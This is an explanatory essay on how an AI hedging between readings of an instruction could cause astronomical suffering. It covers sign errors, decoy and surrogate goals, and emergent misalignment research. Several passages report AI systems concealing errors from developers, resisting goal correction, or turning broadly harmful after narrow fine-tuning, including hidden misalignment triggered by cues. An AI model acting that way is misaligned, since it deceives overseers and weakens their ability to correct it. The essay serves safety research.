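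## How could hedging lead to severe suffering?

A bad compromise on the reserve might leave a herd hungry. The same kind of compromise by a system with far greater resources would put many more lives at stake and could in theory result in an s-risk. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines an s-risk as a risk of "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", far more than all the suffering on Earth so far.

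They describe three kinds of suffering outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that this outweighs all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, they outnumber them across everyone who will ever live. Hedging is a worry mainly because it could lead to the astronomical kind, which could happen even in a future that goes well for almost everybody.

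No one has observed hedging cause severe suffering. The argument that it could is about AI systems that don't exist yet, which would control resources far beyond Earth's and could create minds that suffer.

Recent research on s-risks mostly deals with other causes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* divides the causes into side effects of large-scale goals, deliberate harm and natural processes. Hedging would usually cause suffering as a side effect, but the Center mainly studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* lists two priorities for 2026, the personas that language models adopt and ways of bargaining that leave no side worse off. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (Leighton and Veldran, 2026) is more relevant, because its list of dangers includes an AI that copies lives full of severe, chronic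 suffering and one that optimises measures that ignore suffering. *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* says that suffering has received comparatively little attention in AI governance.

### A small share of a vast total

Suppose a much more capable system receives the warden's instruction to look after the animals, along with the resources of many stars. It could cause suffering on a huge scale in five steps:

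1. Under one of its readings, such as "keep as many alive as possible", every extra life is a gain, however bad that life is.
2. The system sets aside a share of its resources for that reading.
3. The total is so large that even a tiny share supports an enormous number of lives.
4. Miserable lives are cheaper to produce than good ones, so the system produces those.
5. The system ignores its other readings when it decides how to use that share.

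The third step is mostly arithmetic. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that one star could support $10^{25}$ minds and that humanity could eventually settle tens of millions of galaxies. Ten million galaxies with 100 billion stars each would support $10^{43}$ minds. If returns grow with the square root of spending, a reading with a one-in-a-million probability gets about a trillionth of the budget, which is enough for $10^{31}$ minds. Even if only one in a billion of those minds were miserable, there would be about 100 billion miserable minds for every person who has ever lived.

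The share could also be much bigger than a trillionth, because a reading gets more of the budget if it takes few resources to satisfy. Each life might take very few resources if its quality doesn't count. Under the same square-root rule, a reading with a probability of 1% would get about half the budget if each unit spent on it scored 100 times as much as a unit spent on the alternative.

The argument is weakest at the fifth step. The square-root model assumes that spending on one reading makes no difference under the others, which is false here because miserable lives score badly under "keep their suffering low". A system that averages properly would count this as a drawback and look for a better way to produce lives.

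Hedging could lead to severe suffering if a system divides its resources among the possible readings of an instruction in proportion to their probabilities, then runs each part according to a single reading. Sotala and Gloor describe a similar case in which the makers of a powerful AI tell it to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Some of the new owners would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty. The division looks fair to the owners, but it doesn't protect the minds they create.

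A small share of resources could also go to a misreading of what people want. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an AI with millions or billions of preferences that spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources on one of them, "free people getting what they want". The AI might satisfy people's spite and vengeance along with their nobler wishes, and so fill their world with pain. It might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity would die out the first time someone wished for that. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples, not predictions, and doubt that an AI would care about people even this much.

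Only the example about spite involves great suffering, and some people expect a tiny amount of care to turn out well. One online discussion is titled *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia*. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares people to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People probably wouldn't want the octopuses to die out or suffer if preventing it were safe and took almost no resources, and AI systems trained on human writing might feel the same about people.

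When people notice that their help is unwelcome, they usually try something else. An AI that did the same would avoid most of the bad readings on Yudkowsky and Soares's list. But this wouldn't protect minds that can't complain or that the AI doesn't count as people.

### Harm that the average accepts

A system that averages across all its readings can still choose a plan that causes severe misery. Suppose it gives "as many lives as possible" a probability of 0.9 and "no severe misery" a probability of 0.1. A plan is worth 10 points if the goal is lives and −50 if the goal is to avoid misery. Its average is

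$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$$

This is better than doing nothing, which scores 0, so the system approves the plan. If the misery scored −100 instead, the average would be −1 and the system would reject the plan. The plan breaks even when the misery scores −90. So if a designer knows that severe misery is bad but records it as −50 when it should be −100, the system will approve a plan it should have rejected.

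Hedging makes the system more careful in this example. A system that guessed would act on "as many lives as possible" and go ahead with either plan. The averaging rule isn't careful enough to stop the milder plan, but it does stop the worse one.

The result also depends on what else the system could do. The table adds a plan that produces slightly fewer lives but no misery. The last column shows the averages after min–max rescaling.

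| Plan | Lives (0.9) | No severe misery (0.1) | Average | Average after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many lives, some severe misery | 10 | −50 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Many lives, more severe misery | 10 | −100 | −1 | 0.90 |
| Slightly fewer lives, no misery | 9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0.91 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The plan without misery wins easily on the plain average, and it would still win if it produced only half as many lives, since 0.9 × 5 is 4.5. The system accepts the −50 only if avoiding it would mean giving up more than about 56% of the lives. That condition is hard to meet, so this route to severe suffering is much less likely than the first calculation suggests.

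Rescaling removes most of this protection. The best plan is now one with severe misery, and even the plan the system had rejected scores far above doing nothing. Rescaling makes the gap between no lives and the most lives count as much as the gap between no misery and the worst misery, so the ranking of plans depends almost entirely on the 0.9. But the numbers for severe suffering may have been large because severe suffering is extremely bad.

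An outcome full of misery can score highest on the plain average only if the misery is useful, and Sotala and Gloor explain why it might be. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and it may be the simplest thing that does so. An AI that builds worker robots or software agents might therefore give them something like pain, perhaps with little pleasure to make up for it. According to one psychological theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and help individuals build up skills and resources of their own. An AI trying to stay in control might not benefit from workers that did this.

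Haste could also lead an AI to create suffering. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that every second of delay in settling space loses $10^{14}$ potential lives. An AI that took this literally might send out workers that suffer instead of taking the time to design ones that don't. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a similar future in which trillions of artificial minds do computational work in terrible conditions because that is efficient.

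We don't know whether such workers would feel anything. If suffering requires something specific, such as a particular kind of self-model, perhaps few of them could suffer, and an AI might be able to get the same work from those that can't. The nearest real example is factory farming, which suggests that a preference for efficiency could either cause suffering or end it. Most people dislike cruelty to animals, yet people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, according to figures cited by Sotala and Gloor. They also report an argument that this happens because people are "not evil, just lazy", and that it would end if growing meat from cells became cheaper.

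### Near misses

A near miss is an objective that is close to the intended one but worse to pursue than an unrelated objective. On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik imagines people asking an AI to fill the universe with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI's concept of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates creatures with slightly abnormal brains who live with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have had no reason to fill the universe with minds.

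People already make mistakes like this. Some Buddhists traditionally free captive animals as an act of mercy. Tomasik quotes reports that hunters now trap birds for people to buy and release, and then trap them again. Hunters would not catch birds for this purpose if nobody cared about the birds.

An AI's near miss would lead to severe suffering only if the error were of a particular kind, and whether it would be is the least certain part of the argument. The faulty design would have to produce minds that can suffer rather than minds that feel nothing, and the AI would have to keep building them after seeing the results. That could happen if it defined "happy" by something like smiling, so that creatures who smiled while suffering would count as happy.

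The error could also come from human values. Sotala and Gloor note that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they thought the improper dreams it might cause mattered more than the pain. An AI that learns human values from history could give such views too much weight, or pick up people's enthusiasm for harsh punishment. Leighton and Veldran worry even about an AI that learns present-day values accurately, because it might make society's current neglect of suffering permanent.

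Caring about more kinds of creature can make a near miss worse. Tomasik compares a human brain, with about 85 billion neurons, to a cow's, with about 3 billion. If the computation needed to simulate a brain is proportional to its number of neurons, an AI could simulate about 28 cows with the computation needed for one person. Many animal advocates think a cow matters more than 1/28 as much as a person. By their standards, a universe of depressed cows would be worse than a universe of depressed people, and it would be more likely if they had persuaded the AI's makers to care about cows. Tomasik offers this only as a rough illustration, since the computation needed might depend on something other than the number of neurons.

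Hedging should often reduce the danger. Suppose a system has ten equally likely readings of "happy", only one of which counts depressed minds as happy. Depressed minds score badly under the other nine, so the system has good reason to build something else. Hedging doesn't help in this way if all ten readings share the flaw, as they might if the system learned them from the same data, or if the system divides the universe into tenths and optimizes each for a different reading.

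Tomasik suggests that near-miss risk rises and then falls as people get better at giving AI systems human values. There is almost no risk if nobody tries, because an AI's goals then have nothing to do with people, and none if the effort succeeds perfectly. The risk peaks somewhere in between, but nobody knows where, so it is unclear whether a small improvement today would raise or lower it. Developers already train language models on human writing and judgements, which suggests that they are well past the starting point, but they might not have reached the peak.

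### Studying people by simulating them

A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to find out, and the more it controls, the more it can gain from knowing. In the reserve example, where value grows as the square root of spending, a full answer was worth up to 62% of the budget. By the same reasoning, a system with the resources of many stars could devote an enormous amount of them to research on people.

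Questioning living people is slow, and many experiments on them would be harmful, so the system might instead simulate people in different situations to see what they choose. To learn how people weigh suffering against survival, it might include extremely unpleasant situations. If the simulated people were detailed enough to be conscious, they would suffer. Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mind crime". Sotala and Gloor add that an AI might simulate the evolution of life on Earth for scientific reasons, which could repeat all the suffering of wild animals.

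The argument depends most on the claim that a useful simulation of a person would be conscious. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious, robustly agentic or both in the near future. That makes the claim worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show that a model of a person would have that person's feelings. A system may also not need such a detailed simulation, since language models already predict a good deal about what people want without simulating anyone's brain.

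The scale is another difficulty. A billion simulated people each suffering for a year would be terrible, but that is only about an eighth of the years the world's population lives through in one year. To create an s-risk, the system would need to run vastly more of these simulations, well past the point where it could learn much from them. Simulating evolution would involve many more creatures, but it isn't an obvious way to find out what a warden meant.

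A system that is uncertain about its goal may also hold back because it gives some weight to the possibility that simulated suffering is bad. It would then have a reason not to run the simulations, to set against their benefit. An AI whose designers told it to care only about human beings wouldn't have that reason.

### Sign errors, which need no hedging

A single error in its program could make an AI pursue the exact opposite of its goal, even if it has only one objective. Tomasik describes an AI designed to maximise a perfect account of human values. A cosmic ray flips a plus sign to a minus, and the AI creates the worst future it can. The more accurately its designers described what people value, the worse this future is.

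*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes something similar that happened on a small scale when OpenAI trained a language model on people's ratings of its writing. While reorganising their code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. A reversed reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a penalty for straying from the model's original behaviour, and the text stayed fluent. Because the researchers had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and only noticed once training had finished. They later suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run, much as workers at Toyota can stop the production line.

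The bug did no lasting damage, and the model could only write text. But the incident shows that a sign error can persist in a professional project and produce competent bad behaviour instead of nonsense.

Participants in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion prompted by the incident, disagreed about whether a later version could be disastrous. One put the chance that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed at less than one in a million, because such a system would most likely fail to learn anything and its developers would switch it off. This participant didn't go lower mainly out of caution about very small probabilities. Another lowered their estimate from about one in 3,000 to about one in 30,000, but still worried that an AI might learn faster than expected or that its developers might be careless.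 A third feared that the AI would hide the error until after its release. Someone replied that deception takes time to learn and that the fault would show up first.

The lowest estimate applies only to a system that starts out knowing nothing. The output of OpenAI's model was fluent because the model had already learned to write, and today's developers also add new goals to models that already know a great deal. The participant thought a bug of this kind was possible in a capable system that took a programmed goal literally, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way. Language models don't closely resemble either that kind of system or one that starts out knowing nothing.

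Tomasik uses a simple calculation to ask whether it is wise to give an AI a goal of reducing suffering at all. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, that the goal would remove all of it, and that a sign error would produce the maximum. If $p$ is the probability of a sign error, the expected suffering with the goal is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

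and without it $10^{-6}$. The goal therefore does more harm than good if $p$ is greater than one in a million. A goal of making paperclips doesn't have this problem, because most futures contain very few paperclips, so an AI that tried to minimise them could make little difference.

Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that concern about suffering does harm overall. The figure of a millionth is only an example, and the threshold changes a lot with the assumptions. If a sign error produced a thousandth of the maximum suffering, the threshold would rise to one in a thousand. If the goal removed only half of the default suffering, the threshold would fall to about one in two million. The calculation also covers only suffering.

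Hedging gives some protection against a sign error in one part of a system. Suppose an AI averages ten equally weighted objectives that all count against torture, and a bug reverses the sign of one. The other nine still count against torture, so the AI avoids it if the scores are of similar size. If the bug reverses the final average instead, the effect is the same as reversing all ten objectives, so hedging doesn't help.

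### How uncertainty can protect

Even a little uncertainty is enough to make a system prevent suffering that is easy to prevent. Suppose two plans each fill a planet with the same number of animals, using the same resources, but the animals are miserable under one plan and comfortable under the other. If the goal is simply to have as many animals as possible, the plans are equally good, and a system certain of that goal would have no reason to prefer either. If suffering matters, the plan with comfortable animals is better, so an averaging system chooses it even if it assigns only a one-in-a-million chance to that reading.

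However, a weight of one in a million will not make the system give up much to prevent suffering. That weight prevents suffering caused by carelessness, but preventing suffering that the system finds useful may require a much larger one. In the earlier example with many lives and severe misery, a weight of 0.1 made the system willing to give up more than half of the lives.

This protection has several gaps:

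- The list of readings may contain none on which the suffering in question matters. An AI might care about human pain, for example, but give no weight at all to pain in software.
- Some reading may favour the suffering or something inseparable from it. "Leave them wild" favours predators and hungry winters, and spreading it to other planets would spread those too. Leighton and Veldran include an increase in wild-animal suffering among their dangers.
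- The system may stop counting unlikely readings to save computation. A reading with a probability of 1% might be the first to go, even if it is the only one that rules out a horrifying plan.
- Another AI may exploit the concern. Sotala and Gloor point out that a system that cares about suffering gives its rivals a reason to create suffering, or threaten to, as a means of extortion.

A more general reason for optimism is that only very specific arrangements of matter can suffer, so an AI with an arbitrary goal would be unlikely to produce much suffering on purpose. Almost nobody wants a terrible future for its own sake either, so, as Sotala and Gloor observe, a future optimised for good things is more likely than one optimised for bad things. These points are less reassuring about a system that hedges between readings of a human instruction. Its candidate goals concern people and animals,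 so the futures it aims for are much closer to ones containing suffering than a future full of paperclips would be.

But Tomasik doubts that near misses cause more suffering overall than unrelated goals do. An AI that gets human values nearly right might create many depressed minds but still avoid causing the worst agony, such as that of being tortured or eaten alive. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would simulate creatures in agony if doing so helped it make more paperclips. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand what consciousness is and create far fewer conscious minds than people would, and so perhaps cause less suffering. Tomasik thinks that the few near misses most like a sign error might be terrible enough to outweigh these considerations even if they are very unlikely, but says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion.

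## What would keep an uncertain AI away from the worst outcomes?

Researchers disagree about how much an AI system should know about the worst outcomes. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues for keeping that knowledge out of the system's goals. A hyperexistential risk is a risk of something worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Yudkowsky's principle is that an AI's design should be far from any design that would cause such an outcome, so that no small mistake could turn it into one.

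An AI with a perfect account of human values, $V$, breaks the principle, because a sign error would give it the goal $-V$. It would also be easy to threaten, because $V$ identifies the outcome it would give up the most to avoid.

Yudkowsky wants AI designs to stay well away from outcomes worse than extinction, but he doesn't hold them to that standard for extinction itself. He thinks any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it, much as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is close to one that gets −34, so the best a designer can do is prevent the error that would turn one into the other. But only a few unusual goals lead to something worse than extinction, so a designer has a realistic chance of staying away from all of them.

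### A decoy for a reversed goal

One apparent fix is to add a decoy term, $W$, so that the AI maximises $U = V + W$. The decoy makes some harmless event the worst possible outcome under $U$. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular long number on it. If a cosmic ray reverses the sign of $U$, the AI covers the universe in these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it in paperclips. Likewise, anyone who wants to threaten the AI would threaten to make the paper.

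Suppose a reversed system has 100 units of resources. Each unit lowers $V$ by 1 point if spent on suffering, or $W$ by 10 points if spent on paper. The system spends everything on paper because that lowers $U$ to −1,000, while spending everything on suffering would lower it only to −100. The decoy has to penalise every sheet for this to work. If it penalised only the first, the reversed system would make one sheet and spend the rest on suffering.

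However, a working system would delete the decoy if it could rewrite itself or build a successor. The large penalty that would distract a reversed system gives a working one a reason to remove $W$. By the working system's present goal, $U$, a later sign error scores −1,000 if the system keeps $W$ and −100 if it deletes $W$. Deleting $W$ also loses nothing, since nobody would ever write that number on paper if the decoy didn't exist.

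Yudkowsky's amended version uses an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway, such as the formation of some rare crystal. A successor without $W$ would let the crystal form, so the system has a reason to keep $W$, though it may be a weak one. If the natural crystals would lose the system 1 point, keeping $W$ avoids that loss but adds 900 points of loss if there is a sign error. The system therefore keeps $W$ only if it estimates the chance of such an error at below one in 900. It might also build a simple machine that prevents the crystals, then delete $W$. The designer also has to set the penalty carefully, because the AI should spend only a little effort on preventing crystals and the rest on what people value.

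Neither version helps if an error reverses $V$ but leaves $W$ unchanged. The system would then seek the worst future for people and still avoid making paper or crystals.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann thinks designers could overcome the deletion problem by making the system value its present goal for its own sake. However, such a system would also resist people who wanted to correct its goal. Baumann concedes that there may be good reasons to change a goal later, and suggests that some decision theories would make this commitment unnecessary. An agent that chooses one policy for all situations at the outset could act as if the decoy mattered whenever that was the best policy.

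Baumann also quotes an alternative from Armstrong, in which the designer picks two excellent outcomes, scores one 1 and the other −1, and scores everything else 0. Maximising the score leads to one excellent outcome, and minimising it leads to the other. But the designer would have to describe an excellent outcome exactly, which brings back the problem of writing down what people want. A system that could reach neither excellent outcome would also have no preference between a mediocre future and a horrifying one, because both score 0.

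### Limited tasks and a single label

Yudkowsky prefers to build a system that never has a complete account of human values. It would carry out limited tasks and avoid any other large effect on the world unless its operators had approved it. On the reserve, it might remove snares and repair a fence but leave the herd alone. It would avoid causing agony because it would have few effects of any kind. And because it would lack a complete account of human values, reversing its goal wouldn't make it pursue a fate worse than death.

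Yudkowsky argues that an early system shouldn't have the goal of learning all human values, since a goal that identifies everything people want also identifies what they most want to avoid. This conflicts with assistance games, in which the machine's job is to work out what a person values.

A limited system could still learn from examples that people have labelled. Yudkowsky suggests that they use one label for death and everything worse. Suppose they instead scored an animal's death at −1 and years of agony at −100. A system that mistakenly sought the lowest score would choose agony even if it took 50 times the resources. If both scored −1, the system would choose whichever took fewer resources. That would usually be death, because making an animal suffer for years requires keeping it alive. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a simple error might still lead such a system to people's full values.

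The single label gives death and agony the same score, which makes a working system worse at avoiding suffering. In an earlier example, a system approved a plan with severe misery because its designer had scored the misery at −50 when it should have been −100. Using the single label means making that kind of mistake on purpose. If every plan would either kill some antelope quickly or leave them to die slowly, the system has no reason to choose the quick death and would have to leave the decision to the warden.

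### A limit that no interpretation can override

The opposite approach is to describe severe suffering to the system and forbid any plan that causes too much of it. The system could still average over its interpretations, but only among the plans that remain:

$$\max_a \sum_i p_i V_i(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(S(a) > s\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $S(a)$ is the amount of severe suffering that plan $a$ would cause, $s$ is the limit, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it. In an earlier example, the averaging rule accepted severe misery if avoiding it meant giving up more than about 56% of the lives. With this limit, the system would reject the misery even if that meant giving up all of them. Unlike this limit, Armstrong's disaster terms penalise suffering heavily inside the average, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh them.

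The designer has several difficult choices to make:

- **The acceptable chance.** If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the system can't do anything, because every plan has some tiny chance of going horribly wrong.
- **Cause or permission.** Antelope suffer in the wild whatever the system does. If the limit covers suffering that the system merely allows, even doing nothing might break it.
- **Whose suffering counts.** If the measure leaves out pain in software, the system may choose a plan that is full of it.
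- **Other disasters.** A plan that painlessly killed every animal would satisfy the limit, so the system needs other limits as well.

Sotala and Gloor propose something similar, a fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. They think it is much easier to give an AI a goal that avoids terrible futures than one that captures everything people value. The fallback goal might simply be to give people more time to solve the larger problem. It is difficult to find tests that people with different values can accept, and to make sure the fallback takes over at the right moment.

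They warn against using "reduce suffering" as the fallback if there are several powerful AI systems, because of the risk of extortion. A limit that covers only suffering the system itself causes gives its rivals less leverage, because the system has no reason to make concessions to stop them from causing suffering. But it also gives the system no reason to rescue anyone.

### Recognising suffering without seeking it

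A system can't reliably avoid suffering that it can't recognise, but the better it recognises suffering, the more harm a sign error can do. Whether recognition helps overall depends on how likely each failure is. Suppose a system that can't recognise suffering has a 1% chance of causing a lot of it by accident. Suppose also that a system that can recognise suffering never causes it by accident, but that a sign error would make it cause 1,000 times as much. Recognition then reduces the expected suffering only if the chance of a sign error is below one in 100,000. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

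The system might be able to use its knowledge less dangerously if a separate program checked each plan and reported only whether it broke the limit, not by how much. If an error reversed the check, the planner would look for plans that broke the limit but would have no reason to look for the worst one. The reversed check would also reject harmless plans, so operators could catch the error by testing the check on a few of them before each use. This protection would be weaker if the planner had its own detailed model of suffering and some other reason to use it.

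Language models have learned about pain from an enormous amount of human writing, and can discuss fates worse than death. It is too late to keep this information out of them, as Yudkowsky recommended for early systems. Developers can still influence whether a model ever uses it to cause harm, so it matters how large a change in training would make the model do so.

### How close are good and bad behaviour?

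The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers first reported this in 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, such as advising a user who was fed up with her husband to hire a hitman. GPT-4o without this training gave none. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to about 50% of the questions.

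The flawed code alone wasn't enough to cause this. When the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class, the model didn't become broadly harmful. Betley and colleagues suggest that the harm depends on the intention the training examples imply. A model that secretly gives people dangerous code is behaving like someone who wishes them harm, and training seems to strengthen that whole pattern of behaviour. In another experiment, a model instructed to be evil wrote the training data, which contained only sequences of numbers. These often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and training on them also led to harmful answers, mainly to questions in a similar format to the training data.

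Stopping training early doesn't look like a simple fix, because the model was still improving at the narrow task as the harmful answers appeared. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules to find a model that learned the narrow task equally well with less broad harm, but they found no strong examples.

These results support part of Yudkowsky's concern, since a small amount of training can make a helpful model behave much more harmfully. But the harmful model did not act like a helpful model with its goal reversed, which would consistently pursue the worst outcome. GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most of the questions after the training, and Betley and colleagues describe the harm as diffuse and not directed at any goal.

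A steering experiment also suggests that the change is more complicated than a reversed sign. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. They then shifted its internal activity in a direction linked to honesty in the original model. The adjusted model did better than the original on a test of honesty, but its rate of misaligned answers fell only to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so restoring honesty removed only about half of the misaligned answers.

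The effect also varies greatly between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. They scored the average change on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result).

| Model | Average change |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
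| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. That may be a sign of progress, but Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the training method may have had less effect on it. Ministral-3-14B's high score may partly reflect a loss of ability, since the training also made it worse at ordinary tasks. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

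The eight behaviours include deception, abusive language and hostility to humans, but not a desire to cause suffering. They are relevant, but far less extreme than building a universe of miserable minds. Researchers also disagree about the causes. Some think training strengthens a hidden "misaligned persona", while others point to the intentions implied by the data or to the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues add that some attempted fixes only hide the problem, leaving a model that passes the usual tests but misbehaves when a particular cue appears.

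### Keeping malice out of language models

Some recent research on safeguards follows from this evidence. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* sets out research on how traits such as spite, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models, and how to steer models away from them. Taylor's earlier *Measurement Research Agenda* focused on finding traits that would make an AI more likely to contribute to an s-risk and testing current systems for them. The Center is still somewhat interested in measurement but now focuses on how the traits arise.

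The Center's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that preventing malicious personas would probably reduce the risks of both extinction and severe suffering. One method the Center has studied is inoculation prompting, which adds instructions to the training data explicitly asking for the bad behaviour. The model then has less reason to behave that way when nobody asks, as in the case where users in the training data requested insecure code for a class.

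This work is most useful against deliberate cruelty. It would do less about hedging, which could produce miserable lives without malice. A kind persona might object if it noticed the suffering, but it could still be wrong about which minds can suffer.

More successful alignment might not help either. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects alignment to reduce some s-risks, but doubts that more of it would reliably reduce them overall. The Center points out that alignment could give cruel people control of a powerful technology, and that an AI with values like most people's might spread life widely without preventing the suffering in it.

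### Redirecting threats

Suppose a mining company's AI threatens to poison the waterholes unless the reserve's system gives up part of the land. If the system refuses and the company carries out the threat, the antelope suffer.

A surrogate goal would redirect the threat towards something harmless. Before any threat, the reserve's owner makes the system care just as much about stopping the company from burning its own money. The company can then threaten to burn money instead of poisoning the water. It has the same chance of getting the land, but if the system refuses, the only harm is that the company loses some money. Baumann's own example uses a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The idea resembles Yudkowsky's decoy, which he arrived at independently, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

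Surrogate goals don't stop extortion, since the system may still give up the land. They only reduce the harm when a threat fails. Baumann sets out several conditions for them to work:

- The surrogate event should be so rare that the system normally ignores it. Alternatively, the system could care about it only when someone uses it as a threat, but it would then need to distinguish threats from ordinary offers to trade.
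- The surrogate threat and the original should be separate. If the system's surrogate goal were to protect the cattle that share the waterholes, poisoning the water would carry out both threats at once.
- The rival has to believe that the system really has the new goal. If it doesn't, it will threaten the antelope as before.
- Carrying out the surrogate threat should be about as difficult and costly as carrying out the original. If it is much easier, the system invites more threats. If it is much harder, the rival may go back to the original threat, or punish the owner for changing the goal.

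The last condition is hard to meet because prices and technology change. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each in two versions, one with an ordinary threat and one with a threat to burn the same amount of money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an advertisement. If the owner refuses, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours in the first version and to burn its own cash in the second. A successful model would be equally likely to give in to both threats.

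The researchers compared three main methods. The first explained surrogate goals in the model's instructions, and the second trained the model on examples. The third split the job into steps, in which one copy of the model detected a threat to burn money, another rewrote it as the ordinary threat, and a third responded without being told about the rewrite. A further test used 1,216 scenarios to check whether the models also tried to stop money from burning when nobody was making a threat.

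| Method | Treats both threats alike | Approximate change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Poorly | Over 5%, or over 10% if the model couldn't reason in writing |
| Training | Best | 9% |
| Separate steps | Almost as well | 1% to 5% |

Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the separate steps because they had the fewest side effects. The models were fairly old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and could only give in or refuse. In real disputes they could also call the police or make a counteroffer, which makes it less clear what it would mean to treat both threats alike. The study also didn't test the other half of the idea, because no rival chose which threat to make. If the agent treats both threats alike, a rival has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The researchers suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat,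 but this could backfire against a rival who doesn't understand the arrangement.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines these improvements as changes to bargaining strategies that leave every side better off, whatever their original strategies were. In 2026, the Center published Anthony DiGiovanni's tests for behaviour and reasoning incompatible with such improvements.

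### Can different value systems agree on a limit?

A firm limit on suffering is easier to defend if people with different moral views would accept it. Sotala and Gloor argue that people with nearly any plausible value system would want to avoid suffering risks (s-risks), though for different reasons.

| View | Position on severe suffering |
|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | It is bad, but enough happiness elsewhere can outweigh it |
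| Rights-based theories | It can violate a right to decent treatment or to control one's own life |
| Prioritarianism | Helping those who are worst off comes first |
| Helping existing people matters more than creating happy ones | New happy lives do little to make up for it |
| Torture can't be outweighed | No amount of happiness justifies it |
| Happiness is the absence of suffering | Extra happiness is valuable only if it relieves suffering |

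This agreement helps a system that is uncertain about morality. If the system gives each view some credence, a plan that avoids severe suffering will usually do reasonably well under all of them. In an imaginary moral parliament, where delegates represent the different views, most would vote for a limit on such suffering if it required them to give up little else.

They would disagree about how much to give up. A classical utilitarian might accept a vast amount of suffering for the sake of a much larger number of happy lives, while someone who thinks nothing can outweigh torture would refuse no matter how many happy lives were at stake. Sotala and Gloor also deliberately leave out of their survey moral intuitions that would make suffering a lower priority. For example, many people think serious wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lists this belief as a possible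 cause of s-risks.

The views also differ over whether to put preventing suffering or extinction first. Some philosophers argue that a person who is uncertain about morality should prioritize human survival, because survivors would have time to work out what matters. The Center replies that people would probably have lost control of the future in many of the worst cases too, so survival alone wouldn't let them put things right. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking first for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other.

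The easiest limit to agree on would forbid torturing beings that almost everyone thinks can suffer, such as people and antelope. But it would not protect insects or software, which could make up most of the minds in a very large future.
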